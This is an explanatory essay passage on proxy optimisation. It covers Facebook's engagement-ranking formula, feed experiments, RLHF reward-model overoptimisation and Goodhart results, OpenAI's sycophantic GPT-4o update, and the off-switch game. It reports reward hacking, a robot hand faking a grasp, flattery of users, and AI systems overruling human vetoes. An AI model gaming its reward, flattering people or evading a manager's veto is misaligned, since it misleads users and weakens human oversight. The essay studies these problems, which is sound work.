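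The user is much more likely to respond to the photograph, but the insult ranks higher because a few more people argue about it. The score is calculated like an expected value, with points in place of well-being. Angry and loving emojis get the same number of points, as do furious and kind comments.

The research Zuckerberg cited was about people interacting with each other. It could support the formula only if comments were a good sign of the kind of interaction that helps people, and remained a good sign once Facebook started selecting posts likely to attract comments.

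### What Facebook's staff found

Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that journalists reported on in 2021. Many of these came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who left the company that year.

Some results were what Facebook had hoped for. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, comments fell more slowly than before, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. But Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt their feeds had got worse.

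Data scientists later wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they also found that angry reactions were much more common on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. These findings suggest that a formula favouring reshares and reactions is dangerous, but they are correlations and do not establish how much bad material people would have seen under the old ranking.

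In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of its posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the post had earned at least 545,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals were doing badly, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

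Peretti had an interest in getting the formula changed, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But he was complaining about a post that had done well, which makes his complaint more believable.

Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain had learnt that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These accounts are good evidence of what the parties believed would work, but the parties also had a motive to blame Facebook for their own nastiness.

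Other claims are weaker. Constella Intelligence, a security company, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 per cent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, but the clashes alone could explain the rise. Brad Parscale, a Republican strategist, alleged that "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos, but he dated the decline to mid-2017, months before the announcement. Nieman Lab reports that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns were near the top of Facebook about a year after the change, according to the tracking company NewsWhip, but adds that they might have risen without any boost from the ranking.

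Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. This is true, but Peretti and the data scientists had made the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers had noticed. Neither article reports a measurement of users' well-being before and after the change, so nobody can tell from them whether the formula did people more good than harm.

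### How a useful sign went bad

In 2017, comments may well have been a fair sign that a post was worthwhile. Such a sign can become less reliable for two reasons once someone ranks posts by it.

Suppose that 200 of the posts available to a user this week have more than ten comments. She would be glad to see 150 of them, such as news of a birth or a funeral, and the other 50 are quarrels she would rather miss. If she opens one of the 200 at random, there is a three in four chance she will be glad to see it. But quarrels go on longest, so if Facebook shows her the 50 posts with the most comments, she sees only the quarrels.

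Ranking has picked out posts that score high for the wrong reason, in this case quarrels. Chance errors can similarly put an overrated treatment near the top of a list like Oregon's. But quarrels don't score high by chance, so predicting more accurately who will comment would not remove their advantage.

The other change is in what people post. Suppose that publishers see the quarrels doing well and produce another 150. The user now has 350 posts with more than ten comments, and would be glad to see 150 of them, or 43 per cent. Having more than ten comments is now a poor sign that the user would be glad to see a post, even for someone who picks at random from those 350. The Polish party's shift towards negative posts is an example of such a change in posting.

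Some people went further and posted comments with no content to push posts up the feed, which hardly anyone had a reason to do in 2017. Until September 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop could count 15 times as much as a like.

Users could also misjudge how their responses affected what they were shown. Zuckerberg once suggested, in a public reply to a user, that people could click the angry face to signal that they disliked something. Under the formula, doing so helped to bring them more of what they disliked. Unlike Jane, whom Mulgan proposed letting choose between chocolate and strawberries, these users might not have known that they were making a choice.

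### Changing the weights

Facebook's engineers could lower the score of a post they thought harmful, usually by half. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. So the penalty had the least effect on the posts that had spread most.

Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in early 2020 and zero from September 2020. Until September 2020, it gave all the emoji reactions the same weight. In 2019 staff suggested weighting them differently, but "the voice of caution won out", as one of them wrote, because the company did not want to judge between emotions. Giving them equal weight was also a judgement, as it is when officials add up different people's well-being.

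After Facebook stopped counting the angry face, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the best evidence in the documents that a weight affected what people saw. But Merrill and Oremus don't describe how the data scientists made the comparison, and Facebook stopped counting one-character comments in the same round of changes.

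Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Washington Post for concentrating on anger in Merrill and Oremus's article, when the extra weight applied to all five new emojis. The totals support this criticism. Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times. At four points per click, anger would have produced 1.7 billion points and love 44 billion. Under the weights of September 2020, when a loving reaction was worth two likes, the insult in the invented example still beats the photograph, by 1.25 to 0.72, because its lead comes from comments.

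Facebook was slower to reduce the importance of comments and reshares. Its ranking boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares would probably share or comment on. In spring 2020 the company removed this boost for posts about politics and health. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. The company had introduced that score as a means to well-being, but by then he was defending it for its own sake.

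In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on political posts or share them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. The team found many of the problems, but it could correct a weight only after people had exploited it, and it often had to wait a year or more for permission.

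### Experiments that change the feed

Researchers can test some of these claims by randomly assigning people to different feeds. In 2020 several teams did this on Facebook and Instagram in collaboration with Meta, then called Facebook. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. One experiment replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts, and another showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. None had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

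These results count against the idea that Facebook's ranking was making individual users much more hostile to their opponents. They conflict less with the internal reports than they seem to. Facebook had just cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, so the teams were probably testing a milder formula than the 2018 one. And when a researcher changes the feeds of a small share of users for three months, a party's social media team has no reason to change what it posts. The changes in posting that Peretti and the Polish party described affect everyone's feed, including chronological ones.

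In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied posts on Twitter, whose ranking also relied on predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users rated both sets, mixed together, without being told which tweets came from which set. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

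| Users' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other party | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other party | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

This fits what Facebook's staff had reported about the company's feed. Ranking by engagement showed people angrier tweets, and political tweets that they said they did not want. But readers felt a little happier as well as angrier, and overall they slightly preferred the ranked tweets. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

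*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such feelings persist by changing the feeds of 1,256 Americans on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, it moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

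People who saw fewer of these posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness nearly 4 points lower, when asked in the feed. People who saw more felt angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. Feelings towards the other party moved by 2 to 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and this change was still detectable in a survey after the experiment, while the changes in anger and sadness were not. The two groups' results were oddly close to equal and opposite, since one group saw 91 per cent less of this material and the other only 23 per cent more. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the true effects could easily differ by a factor of two.

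Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, assigning 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives moved thoughtful posts up the feed, and others replaced political posts or added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly users felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

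The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. People with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X.

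So the ranking of a feed affects how people feel as they read it and, slightly, how they feel about their political opponents. The experiments have not shown that it affects how well users' lives go. An effect may still exist, because the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 of the participants completed the final survey. But anyone who claims that the 2018 formula improved users' well-being or seriously damaged it needs better evidence than this.

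### Asking people what they want to see

If clicks and comments are a poor guide to what is good for people, a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and picking the ten that user most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and made readers happier.

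They were also more one-sided. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other party were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues got better results by keeping the users' ratings and breaking ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, but then the feed no longer depended only on what each reader wanted. A reader may accurately report that she enjoys seeing her opponents insulted, but her ratings don't account for her opponents' well-being.

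*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) is more encouraging about one-sidedness. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did but still contained about as much from the other side of politics. The result may differ from Milli's because these participants arranged a whole feed and had said they wanted a range of views, whereas Milli's users judged one tweet at a time.

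People do not always like the feeds they ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed users about what they wanted and built feeds from the answers. Users preferred these feeds 40 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 38 per cent of the time. They reacted more strongly to the interview-based feeds, both positively and negatively. The interviews helped most when users had distinct tastes that the baseline had missed.

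None of these studies tested what happens when everyone who posts knows that a platform ranks by users' answers. The users in Milli's study rated tweets by people who had been trying to win replies and retweets, and those people might also learn to write tweets that score well in a survey. A platform would also have few answers, because most users never fill in a survey or press a button to say what they don't want. It would have to train a model on the answers it had and rank nearly every post by the model's predictions.

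## Language models trained to maximise a learned score

Companies that build chatbots already do something similar. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word or part of a word after another. It can give a vast number of answers to any request, whereas a feed can only reorder posts that people have written. Nobody can list all those answers beforehand, just as the engineer who automated Jane's isolation chamber could not list everything that might raise her satisfaction score.

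### From comparisons to a score

Engineers usually train a chatbot on human judgements in four steps:

1. They take a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. They repeat this many thousands of times.
3. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers.
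4. They adjust the first model by trial and error so that answers with high numbers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if A leads by two.

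The reward model estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it, which is a poor guide to how much is at stake for them. In Pearce's kindergarten story, four children slightly prefer x and a fifth needs y to survive. If these five were the judges, the reward model would score x 1.4 points higher than y.

The judges also see only the answer, not what happens to the person who acts on it, so they may choose one that merely looks right. In one early experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its scores for unfamiliar kinds of answer are guesses. The fourth step searches for the answers that score highest on this coarse measure.

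### A gold model and its smaller proxies

To find out how far training can push a model towards a learned score before its answers stop improving, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge the answers, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true value of an answer.

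They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They could then maximise a proxy's score and check the gold score as they did so.

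They did this by reinforcement learning and by a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero for the starting model and grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from that model's. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

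The proxy scores kept rising under more pressure, while the gold scores rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of KL, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

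Suppose, to take round figures, that α is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers gives more than 70 per cent of the greatest possible gain, and picking from a million is worse than picking from a hundred. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for 60,000.

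Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy and only β fell as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy barely increased the early gains but delayed the decline. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

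### Why the gold score fell

Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the gold score of the top-scoring answer would tend to be lower than its proxy score (the optimiser's curse), but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score.

Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy will then score longer answers higher, and maximising the score will lengthen answers well past the point where this improves them.

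Their experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the judgements used to train it, but not the gap between those judgements and what is good for people. The models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### How much data buys

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons, but they have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by how often another model, GPT-4, judges the new answers better than human ones. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so long answers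 can't fully explain it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the pattern for data that Gao and colleagues had not found. They prove that the gain in true score cannot exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The proof assumes that true scores are independent draws from a bell curve and that whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the scores.

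More pressure can still help if K is the smaller figure. Otherwise, only more data will help, and very slowly. If p is 1, a company with 1,000 comparisons would need about 8 trillion comparisons to double the limit.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, but on either curve each extra comparison raises the peak score by less than the one before. The fit was slightly weaker when they made the labels noisy enough that a third of them contradicted the gold model.

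The gold model again stood in for people, and Aouad and colleagues say human preferences still need to be tested. If the result also holds for human preferences, making stronger optimisation safe through better measurement takes a lot of resources.

### Pleasant manner and accuracy

A measure can also fail under maximisation without containing any error. Suppose the value of an assistant's answers is √m + √a, where m is how pleasant their manner is and a is how accurate they are. The judges notice manner but can't check accuracy, so the measure is √m.

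The measure works well for some comparisons. It correctly ranks an assistant with (4, 4), whose true value is 4, above one with (2, 2), whose true value is 2.83. Now suppose that engineers have ten units of effort to divide between manner and accuracy.

| Manner | Accuracy | Measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
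| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The highest score goes to (10, 0), which is worse than the even split and even than (4, 4), which takes only eight units of effort. The true value rises and then falls, as the gold score does, and most of the loss comes at the end. Moving the last unit raises the measure by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

A measure that included accuracy but gave it the wrong weight would do much less harm. If accuracy counted for half what it should, the highest score would go to (8, 2), which is worth 4.24, only 5 per cent below the best. At a quarter of its proper weight, the result would be about (9.4, 0.6), worth 3.83. So rough weights are tolerable here even for a system that maximises, and leaving something out altogether is what costs most. (This depends on diminishing returns. An assistant with hardly any accuracy gains a lot from a little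 more, so even a small weight is enough to protect some of it.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove general results of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. If the machine's search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources for something in the objective and get a higher score.

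How bad this is depends on how low the missing attributes can go. Accuracy in the example stops at zero, which leaves the assistant with a value of 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the loss has no such limit when, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In that case, the machine will end up at or below any given level of value, however terrible, if some missing attribute can fall far enough.

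They apply the model to a feed much like Facebook's. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, variety and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. The squares of these amounts can total at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the designer can measure only revenue and interactions, and the other two can't fall below zero, the highest-scoring feed has about 7.1 of each measured attribute and none of the others, for a total value of about 14.1.

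The theorems assume that the machine keeps optimising until it can raise the score no further, and that the attributes compete for resources. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in the score are real improvements if the objective includes the attributes that matter most at the current margin and the machine wastes no resources. For example, an assistant that starts at (1, 9) benefits far more from a better manner than from greater accuracy, and maximising √m helps until the two are equal.

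### Errors with heavy tails

Even a measure that leaves nothing out can fail if it is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. The bell curve has a light tail because its extreme values become rare very quickly.

Suppose the true values of answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure adds an error to each value, and the chance that the error is greater than x is 0.01/x². Most errors are tiny, but their distribution has a heavy tail.

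| Threshold | Chance that the true value alone exceeds it | Chance that the error alone exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.03% |

An answer that scores a little over 2 is probably good, but one that scores over 6 almost certainly got that score because of an error and is probably no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this happens in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Suppose the true value and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the answers above the threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises, so selection gains nothing. If the error's tail is light enough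 instead, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold rises without limit.

Engineers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. This penalty may not be enough if the measured scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in that case, a model can achieve any average score while its KL stays arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. The penalty would not rule out this model, though they do not claim that training would usually find it.

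Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by an ordinary chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. A search for strange strings of text with very high scores found no enormous ones, and the strings were so improbable that using the best of them 1 per cent of the time would have required 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of less than 0.03. So heavy tails are probably not the problem with reward models like these. The test was indirect, because the researchers could see only the scores and not the errors. They also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice.

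Maximising a score can have worse results when the score's error is related to the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case of the strong form. The error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the true value is small, so searching for the highest score drives the true value down to its minimum. But when the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising with the score, even if the error and true value are related. The heavy-tailed case was built to make a point, but the relation it relies on is easy to imagine. For example, a confident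 answer to an unanswerable question may impress judges most when it has the least substance.

### Proxies that suit ordinary behaviour

To explain why sensible engineers choose measures that fail, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) suggest in *Correlated Proxies* that engineers think about ordinary behaviour when choosing them. They call a measure a correlated proxy if its scores correlate with true value in the situations that arise under some base policy, meaning an existing way of behaving. They say reward hacking occurs when maximising the proxy produces less true value than the base policy did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

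One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The designer wants to reduce total commuting time and rewards average speed. This is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But when a system maximised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes were worse than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in the training of a language model.

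The assistants in the earlier example fit this definition. If engineers have always divided their effort evenly, manner and accuracy rise together, and √m ranks every existing assistant correctly. The measure fails only when someone divides the effort differently to raise the score. Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on the starting point, since (10, 0) is an improvement on (2, 2) but not on (4, 4).

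The definition therefore explains how a measure can pass every test on past behaviour and still be a bad target. It also suggests keeping the system close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for departing from that policy guarantees some improvement in true value, and that the penalty must be larger when the correlation is weaker.

A system that can choose from very many outcomes has more ways to depart from ordinary behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a system that selects outcomes by maximising an objective. Aouad and colleagues summarise the paper's result as catastrophic performance with high probability when the set of outcomes is large. The result concerns a mathematical model, and reward models in use have not produced catastrophic performance of this kind.

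### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate answers instead of improving the answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and must decide how much weight to give each. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

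But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before releasing it. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures rather than the testers' impressions, and released the model.

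OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

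The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and it judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If approval is a misleading sign of a good answer, it would mislead OpenAI in both the training and the trial. The expert testers had a different kind of evidence, as Oregon's commissioners did when they read their draft list.

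The update is a less clear case than Gao's experiment. OpenAI changed the score as well as maximising it, so the case doesn't show that the same measure had worked until it was maximised too far. The change was more like lowering the weight on accuracy in the example of manner and accuracy. The explanation is also OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much each change had contributed, and it suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes made the flattery worse.

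### Approval and well-being

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether it was good for her. For much of what people ask a chatbot, the two will agree. Someone who wants a recipe or a corrected formula can usually tell whether she got it. The two are more likely to differ when she asks whether to leave her husband or stop taking her medicine, because she can rate the answer at once but will learn only later how the decision turned out. OpenAI remarked that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

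In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is an improvement, because the effects of bad advice have time to appear. But someone who relies on a flattering companion may stay satisfied with it for years, and OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks of sycophancy. Satisfaction with a product is also much narrower than satisfaction with one's life.

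OpenAI also promised changes that do not depend on user satisfaction. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, and let faults such as deception or unreliability block a release even when trials with users look good. At the time it was also researching emotional reliance, but this was not yet part of the checks. Such tests check for particular ways of harming people. They are useful in the same way as knowing not to feed Jane cyanide, but they don't measure how much good an assistant does.

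A company could score an assistant on well-being directly by randomly assigning people to two versions and asking them some months later how satisfied they were with their lives. The befriending scheme would have needed about 3,100 people in each group to measure its effect to within a tenth of a point. That many people would be hard for a council to find but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The result would be coarse but good enough to show whether one version was much worse for people than the other.

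Training a model on such a score would be much harder. Reinforcement learning requires a number for each answer, and a person's life satisfaction in October reflects hundreds of conversations along with her health, her job and her family. The engineers would have to build another reward model to predict, from a single conversation, the user's life satisfaction months later. Maximising the prediction would favour any kind of conversation whose benefits the reward model overestimated. Some conversations might also change how people answer the question without changing how their lives go, which is what Kaiser feared therapy might do. A trial comparing two versions would share that last weakness, but the company would not have searched millions of possible answers for the ones that exploit it.

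## Proposals for systems that do not maximise a fixed measure

Several researchers propose keeping a rough measure of well-being and changing how a system uses it. To compare their proposals, suppose a clinic has 100 appointments a week and 300 patients who want one. An assistant uses each patient's questionnaire to predict how much an appointment would raise her life satisfaction, then scores each schedule it considers by adding up the predictions.

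An assistant that maximises this total may produce a schedule that nobody intended and no receptionist would have drawn up. People with mild complaints may report large gains straight after a short visit, while patients with dementia may never return the questionnaire. The assistant would then fill the week with appointments for mild complaints and give the patients with dementia none.

### Asking the manager

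Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley would have the assistant treat the score as evidence of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out their simplest case, a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans and let her stop it.

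Suppose the clinic's assistant could move 20 appointments from follow-up visits to new patients. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would do 10 points of good and a 40 per cent chance that it would do 10 points of harm. The harm would arise because follow-up visits catch problems the questionnaire misses. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the manager can tell whether the move would do harm, and will veto it if so, asking her first raises the expected value to 6, because the clinic keeps the possible gain and avoids the possible loss.

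For each of four plans, the table gives the expected value of acting and of asking the manager. In the last column, which is an addition to the original game, the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

| Chance of harm | Good if it works | Harm if it doesn't | Act at once | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a manager who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
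| 5% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 8.05 |
| none | 10 | – | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If a manager judges plans perfectly, an assistant never does worse by asking her before it acts, and it does strictly better whenever its plan might do harm. If she can make mistakes, the assistant should ask when it is very unsure or when a mistake would be very harmful, and otherwise act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational.

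Overruling a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But an assistant that is wrongly certain will also overrule the manager when it should defer.

The assistant also has to believe that the manager's veto depends on whether the plan is good. If it thought she vetoed plans at random, it would expect to do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act, so it would have no reason to ask.

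Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person whose error rate is not fixed but falls as a plan's value moves further from zero. She allows a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 5, she wrongly rejects a plan worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, but wrongly accepts one worth −100 only about once in half a billion times. This is far too optimistic for the clinic, because a schedule that neglects patients with dementia may look ordinary to the manager however much harm it does.

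*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person of limited rationality. The robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty may not be enough, as the second row of the table illustrates.

### When there is nothing left to learn

The manager's answers teach the assistant about her aims, so it has less and less reason to ask. Critics object that once it has learned all it can, it will maximise its best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system unable to learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were maximising the average of the objectives it still considers possible.

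If the best guess is right, this does no harm. But suppose patients do better when they see the same doctor each time, and the assistant's list of things people might care about doesn't include this. The assistant may then interpret every veto as evidence about something else and become confident in a wrong objective. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, points out more generally that learning from evidence guarantees little unless the truth is among the hypotheses the system started with.

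Asking can be useful despite the objection, because even an assistant that knew exactly what the manager wanted might lack a fact that she has, such as that one of the doctors is about to resign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a reason for keeping an off switch.

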